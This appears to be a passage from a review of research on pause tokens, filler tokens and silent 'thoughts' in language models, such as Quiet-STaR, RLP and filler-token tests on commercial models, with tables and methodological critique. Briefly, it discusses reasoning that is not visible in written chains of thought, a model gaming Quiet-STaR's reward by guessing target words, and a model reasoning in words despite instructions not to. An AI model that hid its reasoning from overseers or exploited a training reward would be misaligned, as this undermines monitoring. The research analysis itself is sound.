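To test whether the boundaries matter, Kim and colleagues put the same number of masked pauses in other places. They appended the pauses to the question, as Goyal and colleagues did, scattered them at random through the solution, or put them before improbable words, following the DIT method of Kim, Kim and Thorne. The table shows the change in the mathematics average from ordinary fine-tuning.

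| Model | Appended | Random | DIT | Step boundaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | −1.2 | +0.4 | −3.4 | +6.3 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | −1.7 | −0.2 | −7.7 | +2.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −1.1 | +0.4 | −4.4 | +4.3 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | −0.9 | −1.7 | −5.0 | +2.5 |
| Qwen3 4B | −2.0 | −0.4 | −4.7 | +1.9 |
| Qwen3 8B | +2.6 | −0.2 | +1.5 | +1.7 |

Placing pauses at boundaries worked best for five of the six models, but appended pauses did better with Qwen3 8B. In programming, boundary placement worked best for two of four models, while random pauses worked best for Qwen3 4B and DIT for Llama 3.1 8B. Boundary placement was the only method that beat ordinary fine-tuning in all ten comparisons.

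Two of the competing methods may have been at a disadvantage. DIT normally uses five pauses per solution, and matching the number of pauses would have raised that to about 16. The paper also doesn't specify whether the model trained with appended pauses had them at inference. Without them, it would have had to begin its answers in an unfamiliar format, which hurt performance badly in the 2023 experiments.

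Masking also seems to matter. In the four smaller models, training the model to predict the boundary pauses gave averages 2.6 to 7.0 points lower than masking them, and slightly lower than ordinary fine-tuning. Excluding AMC23 narrows the gap with masking to 0.7 to 2.5 points. The comparison changes two things at once, because a model trained to predict pauses will presumably also write them when it answers. If extra positions at inference helped much, that model should have scored higher.

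The masking result is also evidence against using the second pilot to explain the gains. Unmasked pauses made the full stop almost as informative as masked pauses did, but they didn't improve accuracy. As with DIT, the experiments lack a useful control that leaves the first word of every step out of the loss without inserting a pause.

### Does the model forget less?

Kim and colleagues support their claim about forgetting with five tests of general knowledge and common sense. Qwen3 1.7B averaged 46.0 on these tests before fine-tuning. After fine-tuning on mathematics, it averaged 47.1 with the ordinary method and 50.3 with boundary pauses. Fine-tuning on programming lowered the average by about two points with the ordinary method and raised it by about two points with boundary pauses.

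Those results don't extend to the larger Qwen models or the two smaller Llamas. After mathematics training, all four scored 0.1 to 1.0 points lower on the general tests with boundary pauses than with ordinary fine-tuning. Placing pauses at boundaries wasn't necessary for Qwen3 1.7B either. With randomly placed pauses, it scored 49.9 after mathematics training and 49.7 after programming training, compared with 48.9 for boundary pauses after programming. Retention alone also can't explain scores above the original model's. The model must have learned something from the training, perhaps how to answer in the expected format.

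Another analysis follows individual GSM8K and MATH problems. Qwen3 1.7B still solved 89.2 per cent of the problems it could solve before fine-tuning when trained with the ordinary method, and 90.0 per cent with boundary pauses. It solved 38.2 and 41.1 per cent, respectively, of the problems it couldn't solve before. Weighted by the number of problems in each group, about three-quarters of the advantage of boundary pauses came from newly solved problems and the rest from problems it could already solve.

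The best evidence that pauses preserve something comes from entropy at the start of a new step. Entropy measures how evenly a model spreads its probability over the possible next tokens. On MMLU questions, entropy at this point was 0.71 before fine-tuning, 0.40 after the ordinary method and 0.46 with boundary pauses. Averaged over all tokens, it was nearly the same for both methods. Boundary pauses therefore keep probability more evenly spread over ways to begin the next step, as one would expect if fine-tuning no longer trains the full stop to predict that beginning. On the four tests measured, they recovered only between a sixth and two-fifths of the lost entropy.

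### Reinforcement learning

A model that is less certain how to continue might try more varied solutions, which could help reinforcement learning. Kim and colleagues tested this with GRPO, which Ramji and colleagues also used and which compares several attempts at the same problem. The model writes eight solutions without pauses. The training procedure then inserts masked pauses at their step boundaries when it computes the model's update.

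Reward rose faster with pauses, but the final scores hardly differed. Pauses raised the average score on four mathematics tests by 1.3 points for Qwen3 1.7B and 0.4 points for Qwen3 4B. With pauses, the 4B model solved three more AMC23 problems but scored 23.9 per cent on Minerva, compared with 30.2 per cent without them. Its average on the three tests other than AMC23 was 2.0 points lower with pauses.

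Early in training, the pause version more often produced both right and wrong solutions to the same problem. GRPO learns only from such mixed results, because it rewards attempts that beat their group's average. Kim and colleagues take the mixed results as a sign that pauses had preserved variety in the model's solutions. But a model that starts with mostly wrong answers will also produce more mixed results as soon as it improves, so they may be a result of faster learning rather than its cause.

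### Delimiters that the model writes

In *Think in Sentences*, Liu, Li and Xu (2026) also put an extra token at boundaries, after every sentence of the question and the answer, but they train the model to predict the token and keep it at inference. They fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on general instructions with this method and compared it with ordinary fine-tuning and with appending ten pause tokens. DROP tests reading comprehension with some arithmetic, and MMLU-Pro is a harder version of MMLU.

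| Training | GSM8K | MATH | DROP | MMLU | MMLU-Pro | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 72.5 | 30.9 | 48.5 | 59.0 | 34.3 | 26.9 |
| Appended pauses | 75.4 | 33.5 | 56.0 | 56.1 | 35.7 | 24.2 |
| Sentence delimiters | 74.9 | 31.6 | 54.3 | 60.1 | 40.7 | 27.4 |

Delimiters improved every score, while appended pauses did better on the first three tests and worse on the others. When Liu and colleagues removed the delimiters from the fine-tuned model's input, its GSM8K score fell to 71.4, below the score from ordinary fine-tuning. Its DROP score fell to 50.9, which was still above ordinary fine-tuning. This model therefore depends on the delimiters at inference, although the change of format may account for some of the drop.

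Part of the benefit needs no fine-tuning. Liu and colleagues also tested putting the delimiters only in the prompt and its worked examples, and Qwen2-7B's score rose from 73.9 to 81.7 on GSM8K and from 38.1 to 50.6 on DROP. Placing the same number of delimiters at random helped a little, and placing them at sentence ends helped more. DeepSeek-V3, a much larger model, gained only 0.3 points on GSM8K but 4.0 on DROP.

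They conclude that delimiters mainly help the model reason step by step, because fine-tuning with them raised its MMLU score by 1.1 points when it wrote out its reasoning but lowered it by 0.7 when it answered directly. DROP doesn't fit that explanation, since the model answers it without written reasoning. There the delimiters may make the passage easier to divide up. Liu and Ding (2025) found in *Information Integration in Large Language Models is Gated by Linguistic Structural Markers* that models rely more on explicit marks such as punctuation than on grammar or meaning when they combine information across a sentence boundary.

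### Pauses between the paragraphs of a long text

Language models often overlook information in the middle of a long text. Begin, Agrawal and colleagues tried to correct this in *Pause-Tuning for Long-Context Comprehension* (2025) by inserting a pause token after every paragraph, both in fine-tuning and at inference. They hid a fact in texts of 1,000 to 128,000 tokens, asked for it, and had a model grade each answer from 1 to 10. Scores rose by an average of 10.6 per cent for Llama 3.2 3B and 3.6 per cent for Llama 3.1 8B.

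Most of the 3B model's gain comes from one length. At 32,000 tokens, its score rose from 3.75 to 6.29, but the first figure is strangely low, since the same model scored 5.73 on texts twice as long. At 128,000 tokens, the pauses lowered its score from 5.15 to 4.56. With three hidden facts, the fine-tuned 3B model did worse than the original at every length and got the minimum score at 32,000 tokens and above. Fine-tuning improved the 8B model's score on that test, but the model did better without fine-tuning when each pause came with an instruction to stop and absorb the text.

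The control can't show whether the gains come from the pauses or from the fine-tuning. Fine-tuning the 8B model without pauses lowered its scores by 43 per cent, and even at 1,000 tokens they fell from 10 to 5.6. Either that training run went badly wrong, or the scores belong to the test with three facts, where the original model's scores are similar and this control is missing.

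## Quiet-STaR and trained internal rationales

Pause tokens have no content, so they can help only through the positions they add and their effect on training. In *Quiet-STaR*, Zelikman, Harik and colleagues (2024) instead trained a 7-billion-parameter model to write a short thought in words after every token of a web page and use it to predict the next few tokens. The model then scored higher on mathematics and common-sense questions, although it had not trained on those tests. A later version of the method produces a similar gain in a model that writes no thoughts when it answers. Much of the benefit may therefore come from the training rather than from longer computation before each word.

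### From questions to ordinary text

Quiet-STaR extends STaR, the Self-Taught Reasoner, which Zelikman and colleagues introduced in 2022. In STaR, a model writes a rationale and an answer for each question in a set. The experimenter discards the attempts that end in a wrong answer, fine-tunes the model on the rest and repeats this with the improved model. The fine-tuning is ordinary next-token training, as *How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning* (2025) explains. The model can solve harder questions after each round, but the method needs questions with known answers.

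Ordinary text can be used to judge a model's thoughts, because the words that come next serve as the answer. A written proof, for example, leaves out steps, and a model that fills them in should predict the next line better. Zelikman and colleagues therefore count a thought as useful if it raises the probability the model gives to the real continuation. They point out that a perfect language model would gain nothing from thoughts, because it would already give every continuation its true probability. Thoughts can help only a model that can't work everything out in one pass.

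### Writing all the thoughts in parallel

A 256-token text with a 12-token thought after every token needs 3,072 thought tokens. Writing them one at a time would take 3,072 passes through the model. Zelikman and colleagues reduce this to about 12, because a single pass produces a prediction at every position. After "the cat sat", for example, the model might sample "orange" to follow "the", "saw" to follow "cat" and "down" to follow "sat". Each of these words begins a separate thought, and the next pass adds a second token to all of them.

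An attention mask, which controls what each position can attend to, keeps the thoughts separate. A thought token can attend to the text before its thought and to earlier tokens of the same thought. "Saw" can attend to "the cat", but not to "orange" or "sat". The total computation is still large because every pass processes one new token for each of the 256 positions.

The mask also prevents thoughts from attending to one another. A 12-token thought adds about 12 serial passes before one prediction. Unlike in chain of thought, the model starts again after the next word and loses anything it worked out that the text doesn't reflect.

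Quiet-STaR marks the start and end of each thought with two learned tokens. Their embeddings start as copies of the em dash's embedding, since writers often use that dash for a pause or an aside. Training multiplies their gradients by 100 so they adapt faster. The experimenter inserts both tokens and fixes the length of the thought, so the model can't choose when to start or stop thinking.

### Mixing two predictions

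At first the thoughts make predictions worse, because the model has never seen text interrupted in this way. Zelikman and colleagues therefore add a mixing head, a small three-layer network that compares the model's vectors before and after the thought and outputs a weight w. In the notation of Huang, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *Fast Quiet-STaR*, the combined prediction is

log p = w log p(without the thought) + (1 − w) log p(with the thought).

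The mixing head lets the model rely mostly on its ordinary prediction early in training, then give the thoughts more weight as they improve. When Zelikman and colleagues removed it and used only the prediction after the thought, the model quickly learned to ignore its thoughts, and its scores on other tasks didn't improve. However, if the mixing head gives a thought no weight, even a perfect thought can't improve the prediction, so training doesn't reinforce it.

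### Rewarding the better thought

Zelikman and colleagues score each thought on several of the tokens that follow it, because a thought may capture the meaning of what follows without predicting the exact next word. For example, if the text reads "the cat sat", the model predicts the word after "cat" following a thought there. Whatever it predicts, training then supplies the real word, "sat", and the model predicts the word after that. With 12-token thoughts, predicting more than one token ahead raised GSM8K accuracy by 0.3 percentage points and CommonsenseQA accuracy by 3.1. Predicting more than two tokens ahead didn't help further.

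The model can't learn which thoughts to write by ordinary gradient descent, because sampling a word is a discrete choice. Training instead uses REINFORCE, a reinforcement learning method from 1992 that makes a sampled output more probable in proportion to its reward. The model writes several thoughts at each position, and the reward for one of them is

r = log p(true continuation with this thought) − log p̄,

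where p̄ is the average for all the thoughts at that position. Suppose two thoughts give the true continuation probabilities of 0.30 and 0.10, so that the average is 0.20.

| Thought | Probability of the true continuation | Reward | Effect on training |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.30 | log(0.30 / 0.20) = +0.405 | Becomes more probable |
| Second | 0.10 | log(0.10 / 0.20) = −0.693 | None, because training drops negative rewards |

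Zelikman and colleagues dropped the negative rewards because this made training more stable, though they acknowledge that it may introduce some bias. Dropping them also makes the method more like STaR, which learns only from successful attempts. Huang and colleagues instead describe the average as a mean of the logarithms, which would give rewards of +0.549 and −0.549, with the same thought receiving the positive reward.

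The reward compares thoughts only with one another. If the model would have given the continuation a probability of 0.40 without a thought, the first thought still earns +0.405, although it made the prediction worse. The mixing head can reduce the effect of such thoughts on the final prediction by giving them less weight. Zelikman and colleagues also tried rewarding each thought by how much it improved on the prediction without one. Comparing thoughts with one another scored about 0.5 points higher on GSM8K and 3 points higher on CommonsenseQA.

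Quiet-STaR also uses an ordinary next-token loss, so the model learns from the web pages themselves as well as from its thoughts. This loss trains the mixing head and keeps improving the model's direct predictions.

### The results with Mistral 7B

Zelikman and colleagues continued training Mistral 7B, mainly on OpenWebMath, a collection of mathematical web pages, and in a separate run on C4. The model then answered test questions without examples or written reasoning.

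| Training | GSM8K | CommonsenseQA |
|---|---|---|
| None beyond the original model | 5.9 | 36.3 |
| Quiet-STaR on C4 | 8.1 | 42.6 |
| Quiet-STaR on OpenWebMath | 10.9 | 47.2 |

The smaller gains on C4 fit Zelikman and colleagues' expectation that general web text contains fewer words that require reasoning. The GSM8K scores are now only of historical interest, since the much smaller Qwen3-1.7B solved about 80 per cent of those problems in Kim and colleagues' experiments when it wrote out its reasoning.

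The scores also depend on the model's confidence in the right answer. In the formula that Huang and colleagues give for this evaluation, the score for each question is the probability of the right answer divided by the total probability of all the candidates. A model that gives the right option 0.4 and the other four 0.15 each scores 40 per cent on that question. If training raises that share to 60 per cent, the score rises by 20 points, although the model would choose the same option. Some of the improvement could therefore come from greater confidence rather than more correct answers.

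A control is important because the Quiet-STaR model also trained on more text than the original model. Zelikman and colleagues trained the same model on the same pages without thoughts, and they report that the thinking model predicted difficult tokens better. They plot the control's test scores but don't state them, and they measure their headline gains of 5.0 and 10.9 points against the original model. Huang and colleagues say the training used only 0.2 million tokens, which is far too few to teach a model much mathematics but might still change how it answers.

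An appendix shows five solutions from each model to one GSM8K question about a woman who sells duck eggs. The original model and the control each got one of the five right, and the Quiet-STaR model got four. Its remaining solution repeats a subtraction without computing it. One question is weak evidence, but it suggests that the extra text alone didn't produce the improvement.

Silent thoughts also seemed to help when the model wrote out its reasoning. The model wrote eight solutions to each of 128 GSM8K problems, and the most common answer was taken as final. Accuracy was 47.7 per cent (61 problems) with silent thoughts and 40.6 per cent (52 problems) without them. The standard error of the difference is about 6 points if the two sets of results are independent, so the 7-point gain could be chance.

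### Longer thoughts and harder words

Quiet-STaR's scores rose consistently with thought length. When Huang and colleagues repeated the experiment on four tests, Mistral 7B averaged 32.0 before training, 34.5 with 8 thought tokens, 37.7 with 12 and 39.2 with 16, although the longest version also looked eight tokens ahead instead of four. Longer thoughts contain more words and require more forward passes, so these results can't show whether the model benefits from the content or the computation.

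More training did not always improve scores. Several of Zelikman and colleagues' curves eventually fell, and Huang and colleagues saw scores peak at about 100 steps. Zelikman and colleagues suggest that the role of the thoughts may change during training, because nothing in the training ties them to the test questions.

Thoughts made little difference on the average token, and most of the improvement came from a few difficult ones, such as the name of a theorem or the start of the next step in a proof. In one example, where a web page explains how to produce magnesium nitride, the model's thought contains the start of the reaction's equation, which makes it easier to predict that the page will mention heating the metal. Such examples support the idea that thoughts help the model recall relevant information. But any second prediction tends to help most where the first was poor, because there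 is more room for improvement. The larger gains on difficult tokens would be more convincing evidence if a separate model had rated the difficulty.

The thoughts require a lot of extra computation. Huang and colleagues measured the time Mistral 7B took to produce its first token after a prompt and found that it rose from 0.028 seconds without thoughts to 0.305 with 8 thought tokens and 0.738 with 16. A 7-billion-parameter model with 16-token thoughts does about as much arithmetic per word as an ordinary model with more than 100 billion parameters. In an appendix, Zelikman and colleagues adjust for compute by plotting the same scores against the number of thought and text tokens used in training. This makes it fairer to compare short thoughts with long ones, but the appendix doesn't compare the method with a larger model that takes the same amount of computation to run.

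### Are worded thoughts better than pauses?

Zelikman and colleagues conclude that thoughts in words are more effective than pause tokens. They report that Quiet-STaR gained 10.9 points on CommonsenseQA, compared with the 1.9 points that Goyal and colleagues gained by adding pauses in fine-tuning. Quiet-STaR also improved results on GSM8K, where the pauses worsened them. Zelikman and colleagues regard a pause as a restricted form of Quiet-STaR in which one meaningless token replaces the thought.

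The two experiments differ in too many ways for this comparison to isolate the effect of the words. Goyal and colleagues used a model with about a billion parameters, roughly a seventh the size of Mistral 7B, and fine-tuned it on each test's training questions. Zelikman and colleagues trained on web pages and tested the model without task-specific fine-tuning. The pauses also came in blocks of 10 or 50 after the question, while the thoughts followed every token. When Goyal and colleagues also included pauses in pretraining, their gain on CommonsenseQA was about 8 points, much closer to the Quiet-STaR result.

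A fair test would train identical copies of one model on the same text, with the same markers, look-ahead and mixing head. One copy would write thoughts between the markers. Another would have an equal number of pause tokens there, preferably each with its own embedding, since Galashov and colleagues' results suggest this may help. These two copies would process the same number of positions, but writing thoughts would also add serial steps.

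To separate the effect of the words from the effect of the serial steps, a third copy could write thoughts of the same length but make its predictions after reading thoughts from another document. It would do the same amount of computation in the same number of steps, but without relevant content. A fourth copy would train without insertions on enough additional text to use the same computation. Testing every copy with and without its insertions would then show how much of each gain is stored in the parameters.

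### Training the thoughts away

Huang and colleagues tested a version without thoughts at inference. They trained Mistral 7B and Alibaba's Qwen2.5 7B in stages. The models first wrote 16 thought tokens at each position, then 12, then 8, and in the final stage learned to predict the next word directly. The table shows average scores on CommonsenseQA, GSM8K, PIQA (physical common sense) and SIQA (social situations).

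| Method | Thought tokens at inference | Mistral 7B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0 | 32.0 | 48.7 |
| Quiet-STaR | 8 | 34.5 | 49.3 |
| Quiet-STaR | 16 | 39.2 | 57.5 |
| Fast Quiet-STaR | 12 | 43.1 | 55.1 |
| Fast Quiet-STaR | 8 | 41.7 | 53.5 |
| Fast Quiet-STaR | 0 | 41.0 | 54.4 |

Without thoughts, the final Mistral model scored 9.0 points higher than the original and only 0.7 points lower than the version with 8 thought tokens. The final Qwen model scored slightly higher without thoughts than with 8. When run without thoughts, both models take as long to answer as the originals because they process the same number of tokens through the same layers.

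Extra computation at inference therefore can't explain these gains, though it may have mattered during training. A model that works something out over 16 tokens can provide a better target for one that must answer in a single pass, which may then learn to reach the same result directly. Ramji and colleagues' comparison with stepwise internalisation, which gradually removes written reasoning, showed that a model can keep much of the benefit of reasoning this way.

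Shortening the thoughts gradually made a clear difference. When Huang and colleagues went straight from 16 thought tokens to none, Mistral 7B's four scores averaged 35.8 (the paper prints 38.1, which doesn't match those scores), and the model kept about half of the 7.2 points it had gained with 16-token thoughts. Lengthening the thoughts from stage to stage didn't help, which makes it less likely that the extra training steps alone explain the result.

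The experiment lacks a model trained on the same mathematical text for the same number of steps, but without thoughts. Some scores suggest that such training alone might have helped. PIQA questions have two answers, so guessing would score 50 per cent, but the original Mistral model scored 45.9 and Quiet-STaR with 8 thought tokens scored 49.1. The models apparently had trouble with the test's format, and almost any further training might have reduced that trouble.

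The final stage makes this control more important. Huang and colleagues weight the gradient on each correct next word by a reward, defined as the thinking model's loss on that word minus the loss of the model without thoughts. If the thinking model has a loss of 0.5 and the other model has a loss of 1.5, the reward is −1, so the formula as printed would make the correct word less probable where the model needs to improve. If the code drops negative rewards, as Quiet-STaR does, the final stage is just next-token training on words that the model already predicts better without thoughts than with them. Neither reading fits the explanation that the model learns to imitate its own thoughts.

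The improvement extends to written reasoning. The Mistral model wrote six solutions to each GSM8K problem, and the most common answer was correct 43.3 per cent of the time before training and 52.4 per cent afterwards, both times without silent thoughts. Zelikman and colleagues reported a 7.1-point gain on written reasoning with thoughts, so that gain may not have required thoughts at inference either.

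### Rewarding a correct next word

*Quiet-STaR* was an early example of what *Diversity or Precision?* (2025) calls next-token reasoning, in which a model reasons about ordinary text and learns from whether the reasoning helped it predict the continuation. Dong, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Pre-Training*, replaced the short thoughts with long chains of reasoning and simplified the reward. The model reasons about a passage, then predicts how it continues. The reward is 1 if the prediction exactly matches the start of the real continuation and 0 otherwise.

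Dong and colleagues chose this reward because they believe a model can exploit Quiet-STaR's reward by repeating the target word in its thought. The model doesn't see the target when it writes the thought, so it would have to guess the word. In one of Zelikman and colleagues' examples, the thought comes close, with the phrase "to be the more difficult" just before the real text calls a task the "trickiest for students".

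Guessing in this way shouldn't normally help the model. If it guesses the next word correctly 30 per cent of the time, and gives the correct word a probability of 0.9 after a right guess and 0.05 after a wrong one, its average log-probability is −2.13. That is worse than the −1.20 it would get by always giving the correct word a probability of 0.30. But because Quiet-STaR drops negative rewards, training reinforces the lucky guesses and ignores the others. The concern is therefore reasonable, although Dong and colleagues don't measure how often models guess this way.

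R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, a reasoning model with 14 billion parameters, was trained on 4,428 competition problems and their solutions. A smaller model first picked out the tokens that were hard to predict. The 14-billion-parameter model then made eight attempts at predicting each of these tokens, writing up to about 8,000 tokens per attempt, and was updated with GRPO, which compares the attempts in each group. The table shows how often it correctly predicted the next token in solutions held back from training.

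| Method | Easy tokens | Medium tokens | Hard tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate prediction, original model | 41.6 | 29.5 | 20.4 |
| Reasoning first, original model | 3.3 | 1.7 | 1.4 |
| Reasoning first, after training | 45.1 | 33.6 | 23.8 |

Before training, reasoning about the next token made predictions less accurate, so most of the improvement came from learning an unfamiliar task. After training, thousands of tokens of reasoning raised accuracy by 3 to 4 points over immediate prediction. Even that comparison isn't quite fair, because the model that predicted immediately hadn't trained on competition solutions.

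Dong and colleagues trained a control on the same solutions by ordinary next-token prediction, but they don't describe matching its computation to that of reinforcement pretraining. On 200 reasoning questions, the original model scored 51.2 per cent, the control 10.7 and the model with reinforcement pretraining 56.3. The control probably scored so low because training on concise solutions stopped it from reasoning at length. It is therefore a poor baseline for judging how much the new method adds. The original model is a better baseline, and the gain over it was 5.1 points, or about ten questions.

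### Rewarding better predictions at equal computation

Hatamizadeh, Akter and colleagues (2025), in *RLP*, returned to a reward based on probabilities. RLP stands for reinforcement learning pretraining, and most of the researchers work at NVIDIA. The model writes 16 thoughts at one randomly chosen position in each document, with up to 2,048 tokens per thought. The reward for a thought is

r = log p(next token with the thought) − log p̄(next token without it),

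where p̄ comes from a slowly updated average of the model's own earlier parameters. Training then compares each reward with the group's average. For G thoughts, it uses

A = G/(G − 1) × (r − mean of the group),

and makes a thought more probable if A is positive and less probable if A is negative. Unlike Quiet-STaR, RLP has no mixing head and no ordinary next-token loss, and it updates the model only through the thought tokens.

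The comparison with a prediction made without thinking has no effect on training, although it is central to how Hatamizadeh and colleagues explain the method. The second term of r is the same for all the thoughts at a position, so subtracting the group's mean removes it. In the earlier example, the two thoughts gave the true word probabilities of 0.30 and 0.10. Their values of A are +1.10 and −1.10, regardless of the probability the model would have given the word without thinking. Like Quiet-STaR, the method therefore rewards a thought only for being better than the other thoughts at the same position.

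Hatamizadeh and colleagues also tested four update rates for the averaged parameters. The average score ranged from 38.8 to 39.5, and they chose the rate that scored best. In the algorithm they describe, this rate can't affect the training updates, so the differences must be due to chance. They still give a rough measure of how much results vary between runs.

The main experiment with a compute-matched baseline used Qwen3-1.7B-Base, which had only been pretrained. The average counts the science tests twice, once with the model's most probable answers and once with sampled answers.

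| Further training | Text used | Mathematics | Science | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 36.0 | 34.5 | 34.2 |
| Next-token prediction, same text | 170 million tokens | 37.1 | 35.8 | 35.0 |
| Next-token prediction, same computation | 6 billion tokens | 43.9 | 37.7 | 38.0 |
| RLP | 170 million tokens | 49.8 | 42.5 | 43.4 |

Spending the computation on ordinary text produced 3.9 of RLP's 9.2 points, and RLP stayed 5.3 points ahead. That is far more than the variation between runs. (An appendix gives the compute-matched score as 35.6, but that figure belongs to another run.)

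The compute match is only approximate. Hatamizadeh and colleagues count each generated token once, although the model processes it again to compute the update. If a forward and backward pass together take three times as much compute as a forward pass, RLP's total is closer to the compute needed to train on 8 billion tokens. The baseline also used a maximum learning rate of 10⁻⁶, much lower than is usual in pretraining, and they report no attempt to tune it. Neither problem obviously accounts for the 5-point difference, but both favour RLP.

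Hatamizadeh and colleagues also compared RLP with reinforcement pretraining on the same 1.7-billion-parameter model. RLP scored 43.4 to reinforcement pretraining's 41.7 when both used the same text, and 42.9 to 35.7 when both learned from the same number of target tokens. Dong and colleagues had designed reinforcement pretraining for a model that could already reason, so it may have been at a disadvantage.

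It is less clear that RLP teaches the model to reason better about text in general. In another run, on a billion tokens of mixed text, the model trained with RLP scored 5.2 points higher than one trained on next-token prediction with the same text. The lead halved to 2.6 points after both models received the same fine-tuning and reinforcement learning on reasoning problems, which taught the next-token model to reason in writing too.

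An experiment with a 12-billion-parameter NVIDIA model suggests the same. After RLP on 250 million tokens, its average score rose from 42.8 to 61.3, and its score on MMLU, which mainly tests knowledge, rose from 54.1 to 78.8. The model can hardly have gained that much knowledge from so little text, especially as the baseline had trained on about 200 billion more tokens. RLP probably trained the model to work towards answers it had already learned and to state them in the expected form. After further training of both versions, RLP's lead on MMLU fell from 24.6 points to 4.6.

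The length of the thoughts had the largest effect. With a limit of 64 tokens, RLP lowered the 1.7-billion-parameter model's average from 34.0 to 11.5 and its GSM8K score from 54.2 to 2.8. The average was 38.9 with a limit of 1,024 tokens and 42.2 with 2,048, and doubling the limit again made no difference. A model trained under a low limit had apparently learned to write too little to solve a problem. RLP seems to change how the model writes out its solutions, and with a high limit, much of its benefit may come from practice in writing long reasoning.

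## Filler tokens in large models that were never trained on them

Nearly all the models in the earlier sections needed training with their extra tokens to benefit from them. Some recent large models benefit from filler tokens without such training. They solve more arithmetic problems, and answer more questions that combine several facts, when a row of dots or numbers separates the question from the answer. In two of these models, researchers have found intermediate results stored at the filler positions. In a third, some of the gain remained even when the filler tokens could not attend to the question.

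### Dots in place of reasoning

The first experiment on a large model found no benefit from filler tokens. In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) examined whether chain of thought helps only because it gives a model more positions to compute in. They replaced a 175-billion-parameter assistant's written reasoning on eight multiple-choice tests with tokens that each consisted of a space and three full stops. The number of tokens ranged from zero to the length of the longest of 100 chains of thought for the same question. Accuracy didn't rise on any test and fell slightly on two.

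Most of these tests were unlikely to show a benefit from filler, because written reasoning itself added less than 5 points on seven of the eight. On the eighth, AQUA, reasoning raised the score from 28 to 43 per cent, but the dots produced none of that gain. The prompt that Lanham and colleagues print also has no worked examples with dots, and such examples later turned out to matter for at least one model. Pfau and colleagues noted in 2024 that Claude 2 and GPT-3.5 hadn't benefited from filler either, but warned against assuming the same of larger models.

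In *Prompt Repetition Improves Non-Reasoning LLMs*, Leviathan, Kalman and Matias (2025) tested seven models from early 2025, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek V3, without reasoning. Adding full stops after the question still didn't help. Repeating the whole prompt did, with significantly better results in 47 of 70 tests and significantly worse results in none. The significance threshold was loose (p < 0.1), but if repetition had no effect, chance would produce only about seven significant differences, and about half of those would be losses.

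Repeating the prompt helps because a token can't attend to later ones. In one test, the model reads a list of 50 names and then has to give the 25th. The names come before the question, so they can attend to it only in the second copy. Repetition raised Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite's accuracy from 21 to 97 per cent. The prompt padded with full stops was just as long, so the number of positions can't explain the difference.

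### Gains in newer models

Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research reported in 2025 that recent commercial models benefit from filler. According to *Reading Between the Dots*, he found gains for Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Opus 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 when they answered without written reasoning. On questions that chain three facts together, 300 counting tokens raised Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy from 18 to 34 per cent. He also found that repeating the problem improved results in mathematics.

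*Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda, 2026) extended these measurements to 13 models. One task follows Greenblatt's design and nests five to seven operations, as in ((1 + 3) − (15 mod 7)) × 2. The other is to multiply two four-digit numbers. Each prompt included ten worked examples. The filler was the numbers from 1 to 100, placed in the examples and after the question. The table shows the percentage of correct answers without and with filler for nine of the models.

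| Model | Nested arithmetic | Multiplication |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 45.8 → 57.0 | 71.8 → 81.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 31.5 → 40.2 | 61.0 → 65.8 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 51.0 → 61.7 | 96.0 → 97.0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 23.2 → 26.2 | 33.2 → 30.9 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 34.5 → 32.7 | 70.6 → 77.9 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 23.4 → 22.8 | 92.0 → 95.1 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 13.6 → 14.1 | 77.0 → 82.7 |
| GLM-5 | 11.9 → 13.4 | 42.2 → 39.2 |
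| Qwen3-235B | 11.0 → 9.7 | 69.6 → 69.2 |

With 1,000 problems per task, the standard error of a difference is about 2 percentage points at most, so the larger gains are real. But none of the seven open-weight models in the study clearly improved on nested arithmetic, and only four improved on multiplication. GPT-5.5 answered more than 98 per cent of both kinds of problem correctly without filler, so it had almost no room to improve.

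The largest gain in the study is also the least reliable. Claude Opus 4.6 went from 61.7 to 91.7 per cent on nested arithmetic, but its interface doesn't let experimenters write the start of the answer, and the model often reasoned in words despite instructions not to. Baherwani and colleagues discarded those outputs, which made up about 90 per cent of the outputs with filler. The remaining ones were probably for easier problems. They could measure this effect with Opus 4.5, which scored 67.4 per cent when they let it reason and discarded the outputs in which it did, but only 57.0 per cent when they prevented it from reasoning.

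Further tests with Opus 4.5 used the word "pause" as filler. Placing it after the question raised the multiplication score from 71.8 to 80.7 per cent. Placing it before the question raised that score only to 73.4 per cent and slightly lowered the score on nested arithmetic. This suggests that filler is more likely to help this model by allowing extra computation than by acting as an attention sink.

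Opus 4.5 scored about the same whether it wrote the filler itself or the experimenters supplied it. With its own filler it scored 82.0 per cent on multiplication and 53.5 per cent on nested arithmetic, compared with 80.7 and 52.5 per cent with supplied filler. One would expect this, because a fixed sequence adds no useful serial depth.

### Four tasks with known steps

Scores alone can't show what happens at the filler positions. For *Reading Between the Dots*, Kaley Brauer, Claudio Mayrink Verdun and Samuel Marks therefore chose tasks with known intermediate results and models whose internal vectors they could inspect. The two models were DeepSeek V3, which has 671 billion parameters and uses about 37 billion for each token, and Moonshot AI's Kimi K2, which has a trillion and uses about 32 billion. The prompts included five worked examples with filler. The table shows accuracy without filler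 and with one of the most effective amounts of filler.

| Task | Example | DeepSeek V3 | Kimi K2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-fact addition | The age at which Mozart died, plus 93 | 54 → 72 | – |
| Two-fact addition | The atomic number of tungsten plus that of carbon | 21.1 → 24.1 | 27.3 → 35.6 |
| Letter position | The last letter of the capital of Haryana | 61 → 70 | 69 → 75 |
| System of equations | If bec = 50 and cad = 2bec − 21, what is 2cad − 29? | 31.1 → 61.0 | 18.4 → 36.4 |

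The systems of equations also contain definitions that the question doesn't need. Kimi K2 was given a slightly easier version, so its scores aren't comparable with DeepSeek V3's.

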